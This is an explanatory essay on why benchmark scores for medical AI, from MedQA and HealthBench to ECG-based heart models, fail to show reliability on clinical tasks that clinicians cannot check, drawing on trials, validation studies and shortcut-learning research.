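# Why benchmark accuracy fails to predict the reliability of medical AI on tasks clinicians cannot check

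## What does a medical benchmark score claim?

Medical AI is software that turns data about patients into a diagnosis, a prediction, a recommendation or clinical text. The older kinds are image classifiers, which flag signs of disease in X-rays and scans, and risk scores, which use a patient's record to estimate the chance of an event such as a return to hospital within a month. Large language models, which generate text in reply to text, are newer, and clinicians now use them through public chatbots and inside electronic record systems. Developers and buyers compare these systems largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with agreed answers. The usual headline figure is accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right.

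Suppose a language model scores 95% on a benchmark of 1,000 exam questions, and a hospital expects to use it on 10,000 patients next year. The score shows only that the model's answers matched the key on 950 particular questions, in one format, on one occasion. If the patients were in effect more questions from the same pool, the hospital could expect about 500 wrong answers, or roughly 365 to 635 after allowing for a sampling margin of about 1.4 percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for chance in which questions came up. Any statement about the 10,000 patients is an inference that needs evidence beyond the score.

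### How developers build a benchmark

Every benchmark needs cases, a reference standard (the test, later outcome or expert judgment that counts as the truth), a metric that turns answers into a score, and some assurance that the cases were not in the model's training data. These components differ a good deal between kinds of model.

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of a benchmark item for language models. Each item has a context, such as a clinical note, a prompt with standard instructions, a scoring method and usually a reference answer. If the question asks for a patient's HAS-BLED score, a simple tally of bleeding risk factors, the reference answer might be "4", and the model's output either matches it or doesn't.

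Even a multiple-choice score can depend on how a model formats its answers. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 open medical benchmarks, reports that its grader marked models wrong when they chose the right option but wrote it in an unexpected form. GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. To fix this, *Medmarks* uses a grading function that accepts the option's letter, its full text, or both. Formatting probably also explains why the model Command R+ scores 2.65% on four-option questions in Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard, when blind guessing would earn about 25%. Vals AI notes that the model sometimes left out the letter of its answer.

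An image classifier's cases are pictures, and the reference standard takes more work to establish. The developers may have several radiologists read each image and adopt the majority view, or they may wait for biopsy results. If the standard is the majority view, a model that repeats the radiologists' shared mistakes is marked correct, whereas a biopsy would reveal those mistakes. The model typically outputs a number for each image, and the developers pick a threshold above which the image is flagged.

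Developers test a risk score on old patient records. They cut each record off at the moment when the score would have run, and use what happened afterwards as the reference standard. This recorded outcome is more objective than an opinion, but it also reflects the treatment patients received. A patient whom treatment rescued looks the same in the data as one who was never in danger.

In each case the developers must hold the test data out of training. For images, that means splitting the data by patient, so that X-rays of the same chest don't appear in both the training and test sets. For risk scores, a stricter test uses data from later years or another hospital. Holding out test data is harder for language models, because their training data include much of the public internet. Vals AI points out that the MedQA questions have been public since 2020 and that models may have trained on them.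 *Measuring What Matters* (Desikan, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the AI vendor Centific, cites a review of 53 medical benchmarks, 92% of which did nothing about such contamination.

### The main tests for language models

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing exam. One describes a 27-year-old woman with a mutation in a chloride transporter, chronic bronchitis and an infertile brother, and asks which complication of a vitamin deficiency she might develop. The test-taker has to recognize cystic fibrosis, recall that it impairs the absorption of fat and therefore of vitamin K, and choose the option about slow blood clotting. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* page describes a version with 1,000 such questions, each scored 1 or 0.

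This test can barely separate the leading models anymore. In Vals AI's April 2026 table, OpenAI's o1 leads with 96.52%, GPT 5.1 has 96.38% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 96.37%, differences too small to choose a product by. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. In September 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported a score of 100% for OpenEvidence's Darwin model. At the same time, the company released three "production" models for other purposes, free to American clinicians.

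A perfect score means that the model matched every answer in the key, including any that are wrong.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores replies against a set of criteria instead of a single right answer. It contains 5,000 health conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. Physicians wrote the criteria, about 48,000 in all. A reply to the parent of a feverish baby might earn points for asking the baby's age and lose points for suggesting an adult dose. There are too many replies to mark by hand, so another language model, GPT-4.1, determines which criteria each reply meets. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

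The result is the share of available points earned, not the share of patients correctly advised. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, a page that collects published results, lists physicians' replies at 43.7 on the variant for clinicians' own questions, but few people would conclude from this that physicians mishandle more than half of their cases.

A longer reply can also score higher because it has more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) deducts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, which lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench figures on September 22, nineteen days after publication, because it had misconfigured the first run.

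MedHELM was designed to cover a wide range of medical work. Bedi and colleagues worked with 29 clinicians to list 121 tasks, from suggesting diagnoses to drafting discharge instructions and assigning billing codes, and assembled 35 benchmarks to cover them. The nine models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between types of task are still informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, models averaged 0.74 to 0.85 on writing clinical notes, 0.61 to 0.76 on supporting clinical decisions and 0.53 to 0.63 on administration.

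Those bands, however, mix exact matches with ratings. For free text, a jury of three language models rates each output from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, slightly above the 0.43 among clinicians themselves. Bedi and colleagues take this as validation, but the comparison rests on 56 outputs, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.69. The agreement of 0.43 among clinicians also suggests that their ratings are an uncertain standard for judging such scores.

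Rankings also depend on the choice of test. In the Medmarks results of May 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the tasks with checkable answers and eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones. Composite indexes produce a single ranking by giving each kind of task a fixed weight. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* gives 25% to medical knowledge and 40% to office-style knowledge work and using software tools. The rest is split among long documents, reasoning and avoiding invented facts.

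| Test | Model | Score | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | OpenEvidence Darwin | 100% | September 2026 | Bruce |
| MedQA | OpenAI o1 | 96.5% | April 2026 | Vals AI |
| HealthBench Consensus | GPT-6 Astra | 95.5 | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| HealthBench | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| HealthBench Hard | GPT-6 Astra | 36.6 | September 2026 | OpenAI |
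| Healthcare & Medical Index | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | October 2026 | Artificial Analysis |

In the four Astra rows, the same model, tested by the same company, scores 95.5 on the variant that keeps only criteria on which physicians had agreed and 36.6 on the variant built from conversations that earlier models handled badly. A hospital told that the model scores "95%" needs to know which variant that score is for.

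### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy weights all errors equally, so for a model that flags or clears patients, it leaves out most of what a clinician wants to know. For example, an invented classifier might screen 10,000 patients, of whom 400 have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Model clears | 200 | 9,300 | 9,500 |
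| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 200 patients with the condition and 9,300 without it, out of 10,000, so its accuracy is 95%. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 200 out of 400, or 50%. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it clears, is 9,300 out of 9,600, or about 97%. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show that the model misses half of the people with the condition. A program that cleared everybody would be 96% accurate but would miss all of them.

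A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the condition occurs. For example, about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% risk should have the condition. In the table, 200 of the 500 flagged patients are ill, so the model would be well calibrated for that group if it had given all 500 a 40% risk. If it had given them an 80% risk instead, every count in the table would be the same, but a clinician relying on that figure to decide whether to operate would be badly misled.

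Developers of risk scores often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the event receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. It measures only how well the score ranks patients, so halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a well-calibrated score would then understate risk by half.

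Reliability is how consistently a model gives acceptable outputs across the patients, sites and conditions it will encounter in use. Average accuracy cannot show this. For example, a model can be 95% accurate overall while being right for 98% of 9,000 patients at a main hospital but only 68% of 1,000 patients at a satellite clinic.

Vals AI inserted racial stereotypes into MedQA questions, such as a remark that staff perceive the patient as hostile, taking care not to change the correct answers. The accuracy of o1, the top model on the leaderboard, fell by a statistically significant amount for every racial group tested. Vals AI wants more testing before anyone calls the model biased, which seems right. Still, sentences with no bearing on the correct answer changed some of o1's answers, and its 96.52% score did not show this sensitivity.

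### From a score to a claim of safety

The usual argument that a hospital can safely deploy a medical model relies on both a high benchmark score and a clinician who reviews the model's output. Hardly anyone argues that the score alone makes a model safe. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* presents the company's open medical model as "Designed for clinician oversight" and says applications can cite source passages so that clinicians can verify the responses.

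The argument has two premises. The first is that the error rate on real patients is close to the error rate on the test. This depends partly on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The second is that the reviewer catches the errors that remain.

People who reject the first premise often rely more heavily on the second. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a systematic review of 39 benchmarks, calls exam scores misleading proxies for clinical readiness and concludes that every deployment must have robust human oversight. That may be sound advice, but it makes the safety case depend entirely on the reviewer, whose performance none of those scores measures.

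A little arithmetic shows how the premises work together. If a model handles N patients, errs on a share e of them, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, then the number of errors that get through is

N × e × (1 − c).

If a model has the same 5% error rate on 10,000 patients as on the benchmark, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 100 errors get through. If the error rate in the clinic is 10% and the reviewer catches 50%, 500 get through, as many as the hospital would have expected at the benchmark rate with no reviewer.

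The benchmark provides an estimate of e, which may be accurate or not, but no estimate of c, because no clinician reviewed the model's answers during the test. The value of c also probably varies by task. A pharmacist can recompute a dose in a minute, but nobody at the bedside can check whether a patient's five-year risk of stroke is really 12%.

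## Which clinical tasks can clinicians not check?

Recomputing a dose is a checkable task because the pharmacist can tell, in time and with acceptable effort, whether the model's output is right. For many other outputs, clinicians can't do this. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, calls the clinician who reviews an AI tool's work the "final filter". Its examples include a lung cancer flagged on an X-ray, a warning that a patient is at risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and a draft reply to a patient's message. A doctor can look at the X-ray again and reread the message, but can't look up whether the patient will develop sepsis.

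An output can be uncheckable for at least five reasons. People may be unable to see the signal, the outcome may not be known yet, checking may take as much work as doing the task, the user may lack the expertise, or experts may disagree about the right answer. A model can still be excellent at such a task, but reviewers will catch almost none of its errors, so safety depends almost entirely on the model.

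### A signal that people cannot see

Some AI models use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a short tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate whether the heart pumps weakly. Doctors judge this by the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* counts anything under 50% as low, though some studies use 40% or 35%. People with a low ejection fraction may have no symptoms, and early treatment can delay heart failure. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, measures the ejection fraction, but it takes much more time and money than an ECG, so doctors don't scan everybody.

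*External validation of a deep learning electrocardiogram algorithm to detect ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Tseng and colleagues, 2021) describes the Mayo Clinic's model. Its developers used data from 44,959 patients who had had both an ECG and an echocardiogram to train a neural network to identify, from the ECG alone, patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less. The network takes ten seconds of signal from the 12 standard leads, cut into overlapping two-second pieces, and returns a number between 0 and 1, with 0.256 or more counted as positive. On other Mayo patients, the model had a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%.

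A cardiologist can see some signs of a weak heart on the same tracing. Attia and colleagues mention an older score, built from six visible ECG findings, that identified 44.3% of people with weak hearts in one study. But when a tracing has none of those findings, the cardiologist has no grounds for overruling the model, whether or not it flags a weak heart.

The main evidence that such a model helps is the EAGLE trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021). The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to see the model's results or to work as usual, and followed 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG in routine care. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* explains that a positive result triggered an email suggesting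 an echocardiogram, with reminders if the clinician neither ordered one nor explained why not. A negative result went into the patient's record without an email.

Within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the control group. Among patients with positive AI results, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%. Doctors who could see the results scanned more of these patients (49.6% against 38.1%), but the total number of scans hardly differed between the groups.

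*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a different model on 13,631 inpatients in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists. New diagnoses within 30 days rose from 1.1% to 1.5%. Here the doctors did not scan more of the flagged patients, but they seem to have chosen better which ones to scan. Of the flagged patients who had an echocardiogram, 34.2% had a low ejection fraction when doctors had seen the alert, compared with 20.2% when they had not. Deaths within 30 days were about the same in both groups (4.3% and 4.5%), which is not surprising over so short a period.

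*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) pools these two trials with one of 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women in Nigeria. It estimates that the models increase new diagnoses by 36%, or one extra case for every 204 people screened. The paper's text rates the certainty of this finding as high, but its table rates it as low. The low rating seems more accurate, because clinicians knew which group they were in and the Nigerian trial tested an AI stethoscope together with the ECG model. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* attributes a doubling in the detection of pregnancy-related heart disease in that trial to the stethoscope. However, the protocol also required an echocardiogram for every woman in the AI group, and that alone would probably have found more cases.

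Other results are less encouraging. TRICORDER, a trial of an AI stethoscope in 205 British general practices, found similar overall rates of heart failure detection with and without the device, according to NDTV's *AI-Enabled Stethoscopes May Boost Diagnosis Of Heart Diseases*. Detection was higher among patients whom doctors examined with it. But the trial's design paper, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, lets doctors choose those patients, and they may well have picked the ones they already suspected of having heart failure. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software* lists another American trial, of an ECG model with 11,610 patients, as "terminated" and gives no reason. Ahmed and colleagues list it as ongoing.

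The American and Taiwanese trials are decent evidence that alerts lead to more diagnoses, but not that patients live longer or feel better. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither trial was designed to measure those outcomes. The trials also leave the number of missed cases largely unknown.

### Checking only the positives

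An echocardiogram can check the ECG model's output, but clinics mostly follow up only the patients the model flags, so most of its negative results go unchecked.

Suppose a clinic runs a model on 10,000 patients, of whom 3% have a weak heart, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 240 of the 300 patients with the condition and 970 of the 9,700 without it. If the clinic scans everyone flagged, it will find out which of them have the condition. But it won't look for the other 60 patients with weak hearts, who are among the 8,790 the model cleared.

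Now suppose the model's sensitivity falls to 60%, perhaps because the clinic bought new ECG machines. The clinic confirms 180 cases instead of 240. But it would also confirm 180 if the model's sensitivity had stayed the same and the condition's prevalence had fallen to 2.25%.

| | At the start | Sensitivity falls to 60% | Prevalence falls to 2.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 300 | 300 | 225 |
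| Flagged, scan confirms it | 240 | 180 | 180 |
| Flagged, scan is normal | 970 | 970 | 978 |
| Cleared, has the condition | 60 | 120 | 45 |
| All cleared patients | 8,790 | 8,850 | 8,842 |

The clinic sees only the two rows about flagged patients, and a difference of eight false alarms is far too small to tell the two explanations apart. Yet misses have doubled under one explanation and fallen by a quarter under the other. A manager who tracks the number of confirmed cases could easily mistake a failing model for a healthier population.

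In practice clinics know even less than this, because they don't scan everyone flagged. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, Thao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) break down the AI group in EAGLE using a cut-off of 40%. Doctors scanned 343 of the 692 flagged patients and found 78 cases. They also scanned 1,879 of the 10,881 patients the model had cleared and found 24 more cases. The other 9,002 cleared patients had no scan.

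The model's sensitivity in the trial therefore depends on how many of those 9,002 patients had a weak heart, which nobody knows. It was about 87% if none did, and about 53% if they had weak hearts as often as the cleared patients whom doctors did scan. Both figures assume that flagged patients without a scan were as likely to have the condition as flagged patients with one. The true figure is probably in between, since doctors tend to scan the patients who worry them. To estimate whether screening was worth its cost, Thao and colleagues had to use accuracy figures from earlier validation studies instead.

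Those earlier figures may not carry over. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pools five studies in which every patient had both tests, and reports a sensitivity of 86%. In those studies, between 6.0% and 15.6% of patients had a low ejection fraction. Attia and colleagues tested the Mayo model on a population survey in two Russian cities, where only 0.6% of people did. All 4,277 participants had an echocardiogram, so the cases the model missed could be counted. At the threshold chosen in Minnesota, the model had an accuracy of 97.0% but found only 7 of the 26 people with a low ejection fraction, a sensitivity of 26.9%.

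A Russian clinic that scanned only the flagged patients would have seen 118 alerts and 7 confirmed cases, and would not have known about the other 19 cases. Lowering the threshold raised sensitivity to 84.6% but flagged 36% of the population, which would defeat the purpose of using a cheap test to limit the use of an expensive one.

An ECG model can find most cases even where few people have the disease. *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Rhee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a Korean model on 60,711 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from a health-check centre in Seoul. The model found 29 of 32 cases at a cut-off of 40%, although 32 is a small number and some of the researchers work for the model's maker. But a clinic could not tell from the alerts alone whether its model misses a tenth of cases or three-quarters.

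When a model flags a patient whose echocardiogram is normal, the flag may be an early warning rather than a mistake, and the scan can't show which. *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms* followed patients in Leipzig whose first echocardiogram was normal. Those the model had given a high probability of dysfunction were about four times as likely to develop it later.

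### When the truth lies in the future

Clinicians cannot order a test to check a forecast. Many American hospitals use a model from Epic, a maker of electronic record systems, to score inpatients' risk of sepsis. Other models estimate the chance that a patient will die within a year. A nurse who sees a sepsis risk of 20% can examine the patient and may disagree, but the nurse's opinion is also a forecast.

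One patient's outcome can't show whether a predicted risk of 20% was right. Clinicians can check calibration only by following a group of similar patients, and by the time the outcomes are known, the decision about each patient has already been made. For the MESA heart failure score, which Rhee and colleagues used as a comparison, the wait is five years.

Treatment makes these outcomes hard to interpret too, as it does in the old records used to test risk scores. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, doctors start antibiotics early for all of them, and 10 develop it. The hospital would see those 10 cases if the model was right and the antibiotics prevented half of the cases, but also if the true risk was only 10% and the antibiotics did nothing.

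AHRQ gives a hypothetical example of how such a model could fail without anyone noticing. If most sepsis cases in the training data came from intensive care, the model might learn to treat being in intensive care as a sign of sepsis and underestimate the risk on general wards. A clinician on a general ward would see a low score, but a sound model would also give most patients there a low score.

### When checking means redoing the work

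Clinicians can often read the evidence needed to check a language model's output, but the model was supposed to save them that reading.

Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, distinguishes three checks on an answer that cites medical literature. The doctor must confirm that the sources exist and contain the cited information, that the answer's interpretation of them is correct, and that the conclusion follows from the evidence as a whole and suits the patient. Some of these checks take far more effort than others.

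A model might recommend a blood thinner for an 84-year-old with failing kidneys and cite a large trial. A doctor can find the trial and the sentence about fewer strokes in a minute or two. To notice that the trial excluded people with severe kidney disease, the doctor has to read the methods and know that this exclusion matters. To judge the recommendation itself, the doctor has to weigh the patient's risk of bleeding against the risk of stroke and look for relevant trials that the model didn't cite, which more or less means answering the question from scratch.

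Links to sources mainly make the easiest check, confirming that a reference exists, even easier. This helps because models sometimes invent references, but every citation can be genuine while the advice is wrong for the patient. Ashoo, a physician who writes about AI, notes that there is little direct evidence on how well doctors spot this kind of error. He also cites a study of medical assessments by GPT-5 and two older models, in which the rate of support from evidence was only 60% to 65%. If that is at all typical, doctors can't reasonably skip the more time-consuming checks.

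Omissions from a summary of a patient record are harder to check for than false statements. A doctor can look up each statement in a one-page summary of a 400-page record, just as a clinic can scan each patient the ECG model flags. But if the summary leaves out a severe reaction to penicillin, the doctor can find the omission only by reading the record, and the summary is meant to save the time that takes.

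How well a doctor can check an AI-written note or summary depends on what the doctor already knows about the patient. AHRQ reports that in one evaluation, ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, introduced errors into 70% of notes. The doctor can compare such a note with a fresh memory of the consultation. A doctor who meets an unconscious patient for the first time has no such memory to help check a summary of the patient's last ten years. AHRQ also warns that clinicians who let a scribe write their notes may remember less of the visit, which would make the notes harder to check.

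### When the reviewer lacks the expertise

Whether a task is checkable depends on who is checking. ECG machines have long printed an automatic interpretation of the rhythm and wave shapes, which people can see for themselves. Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, interviewed 12 doctors in Stockholm who read ECGs daily or nearly so. One was irritated by a machine that kept reporting changes the doctor had already looked at and dismissed. That doctor could easily check the output but found it mostly useless. Several worried that inexperienced colleagues would rely too much on the automatic interpretation.

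The study was small, and none of the 12 had used the newer AI models, but the problem they worried about is real. People who know least about a task stand to gain the most from a model that does it, but they are also the least able to notice its mistakes. Tsai and colleagues tested their model with doctors outside cardiology, partly because general doctors often read ECGs poorly. A hospital could have a specialist review every output, but a shortage of specialists is frequently the reason for buying the model.

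AHRQ raises the possibility that a radiologist who always works with AI will gradually become less able to read scans without it. If so, clinicians may lose the ability to check a task that they could check when the hospital installed the model.

### When experts disagree about the truth

All of this assumes there is a right answer to check against. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* that this assumption is largely untenable in medicine, because diagnostic categories are often fuzzy or provisional and specialists in fields from radiology to pathology disagree to a degree that would be unacceptable in other sciences. Their editorial reports no measurements of its own, but the clinicians who rated free-text answers for MedHELM also agreed only modestly with one another.

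Suppose two pathologists disagree about whether a biopsy shows early cancer, and a model gives the same diagnosis as one of them. Whether the model's output gets through review then depends on which pathologist is on duty. Examining the slide doesn't establish who is right, so if the reviewer overrules the model, the hospital can't tell whether the review caught an error or introduced one.

Even measurements can be less reliable than they appear. The echocardiogram is the reference standard for the ECG models, and there is more than one way to calculate an ejection fraction from it. The Russian survey used two methods, and Attia and colleagues found that one accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the other. They reasonably kept the method that cardiologists generally consider more accurate, but many people presumably had a weak heart by one method and not the other.

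Whether a result counts as a miss also depends on the cut-off for ejection fraction. Rhee and colleagues' model had a sensitivity of 90.6% for an ejection fraction of 40% or less and 58.6% for one of 50% or less. The developers had tuned it for the 40% cut-off, so the lower sensitivity isn't exactly a fault. But if the model clears a patient at 45%, that result is correct under the 40% cut-off and a miss under the 50% one.

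### What more time, another test or a specialist can fix

These categories are useful because extra effort makes only some of the tasks checkable. A specialist can check an ordinary ECG reading that a junior doctor can't, if the specialist is available before the decision. A clinician with more time can check a record summary, but checking it uses up the time the summary saved. Cabitza and colleagues recommend using several expert annotators, and post-mortem diagnoses where they exist. A later test or an autopsy can sometimes settle a disputed diagnosis. If the dispute is about where to set the cutoff for a diagnosis, adding experts only measures the disagreement more precisely.

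More time or a specialist's help does little to help check the ECG model's estimate, because a cardiologist can't see the signal either. An echocardiogram can check it, but only for patients who get one. Thao and colleagues put the cost of an echocardiogram at $1,801. In the example of 10,000 patients, scanning all 8,790 patients the model cleared would cost about $15.8 million and find 60 cases.

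The clinic could instead scan a random sample of the cleared patients. Scanning 2,000 would cost about $3.6 million. The clinic would expect to find about 27 missed cases if the model's sensitivity had fallen to 60%, and about 10 if the condition had only become rarer, which is a clear enough difference. With 500 scans it would expect about 7 or 3, and chance could easily hide the difference. A sample can show that the model is failing, but it can't show which patients outside the sample got a wrong result. Checking one summary in fifty against the full record has the same limit.

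None of the three remedies works for forecasts. Clinicians usually can't delay the decision, no test shows whether a patient will develop sepsis next week, and a specialist can only make a better-informed guess. A hospital can compare predicted risks with outcomes over many patients, as long as it can separate the effect of treatment from the model's errors.

Clinicians already act on some results that they can't verify. One of the Stockholm doctors compared AI models to the blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and thought that full transparency might be neither feasible nor necessary. Clinicians trust a troponin result without recomputing it at the bedside because earlier evidence from elsewhere shows that the test is reliable. They would need similar evidence to trust an AI output that they can't check.

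## Do benchmarks test what the clinic needs?

When clinicians can't check a model's output, vendors usually offer a benchmark score as the first evidence that the model works. That score helps only if models that do well on the test also do well on the hospital's work, which depends on the test's construct validity.

The term "construct validity" comes from psychology, where researchers often measure things that nobody can observe directly. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen et al., 2025) explains it with the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire. Psychologists collect indirect evidence that the questionnaire works. They compare its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses and with later events such as suicide attempts, and they check whether its questions cover the whole condition. A 1982 review found that the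 inventory fully covered six of the nine official criteria for depression, partly covered two and left out agitation.

Researchers can't directly observe "medical knowledge" in a language model, so they mostly infer it from exams. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most cited recent papers on medical language models relied on public benchmarks made from exam questions. Licensing exams are reasonable evidence about people, partly because everyone who takes one has also spent years in medical school and on hospital wards. The exam can leave out how to get a history from a confused patient because candidates have to learn that during their training. A model can pass without that training, so it may have learned little except how to answer the questions.

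### Exam scores and hospital records

Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, against patient records from a large academic medical center. They took questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis and, for each, found about ten doctors' notes that mentioned the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan section. They removed the plan from each note, then gave the model the exam question again with the note in place of the invented case. If MedQA measures usable medical knowledge, a model that picks the right drug on the exam should usually pick it for the matching patients too.

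| Model | Accuracy on MedQA | Accuracy on matched notes | Accuracy on matched notes when the exam answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Every model did worse on the real notes than on the exam, and the ranking changed. Llama 3 came sixth on the exam and first on the notes. The correlation between the two scores is about zero across these seven models, though the paper describes it as modest. GPT-4 often gave no answer to questions about the notes, which distorts the comparison, but leaving it out raises the rank correlation only to about 0.1.

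For some models, a correct exam answer predicts more about the matching patients than Alaa and colleagues suggest. They compare the last column with the overall figure in the column before it and conclude that a correct answer adds little. But the overall figure includes the cases whose exam questions the model got right. A fairer comparison is with the cases whose questions it got wrong, and those figures can be calculated from the table if each question had the same number of notes. PMY MedLlama was right on 45% of the notes after a correct exam answer and on roughly 9% after a wrong one. For GPT-4, the figures are 29% and about 26%. The exam answer is still far too weak a predictor to rely on, since only Llama 3 was right on more than half the notes even after a correct exam answer.

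The matching is also crude. A note may mention metformin because the patient has taken it for years, which doesn't make it the right answer to a question about the patient's current problem. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge there may be better ways to find similar cases. They suggest that accuracy fell because exams offer answer choices and real practice doesn't, but according to their appendix, the models received the choices with the notes too. Clutter in the notes seems a better explanation, since exam writers include only what the candidate needs, while the real notes contained many more medical concepts, a lot of them irrelevant to the question.

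A much larger comparison found closer agreement between exam scores and clinical performance. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 clinical evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies and compared them with the models' benchmark scores. The rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. MedQA predicted clinical performance best, although it did not capture communication with patients, care over long periods or the extraction of information from records.

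Results from 85 models are stronger evidence about rankings than results from seven, so MedQA scores can help a buyer choose between a strong model and a weak one. But a correlation between rankings doesn't give the buyer an error rate. If every model made three times as many errors on patients as on the exam, the rankings would stay the same.

### Right answers without the picture

A model can also get a question right without using the skill the question was supposed to test. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model learns a pattern that happens to predict the answers in its data and uses that instead.

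In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research looked for shortcuts in questions that pair a short case history with a medical image. They tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. First they removed the images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions.

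That result alone doesn't prove that the model relied on illegitimate shortcuts, because a good doctor can often guess the diagnosis from the history. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged most of the JAMA questions solvable from the text. But the result does mean that a high JAMA score is mainly evidence of reasoning about written cases. A hospital would be making a mistake if it bought a model to read images because of that score.

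For a stricter test, the team picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The text might ask only "What is the diagnosis?" With five options, random guessing would score 20%. In another test, the team took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer.

| Model | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, no image | 40 questions, original image | 40 questions, swapped image |
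|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Without the image, GPT-5 answered about 66 of the 175 questions correctly, compared with 35 expected by chance. The wrong options seem to have helped it. When Gu and colleagues kept the correct answers but replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, the chance level. Either GPT-5 had encountered those sets of options before, or the way question writers choose plausible wrong answers tends to reveal the right one. With the image, the same change raised accuracy to 90.9%, as expected, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

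The swapped images are also strong evidence, although Gu and colleagues admit that the new images may be harder to read. Any remaining case history would also still fit the original diagnosis, and a careful doctor might hesitate when the image and the history disagree. Even so, a fall of more than 30 points for GPT-5 and Gemini is hard to explain if the models were mainly reading the image.

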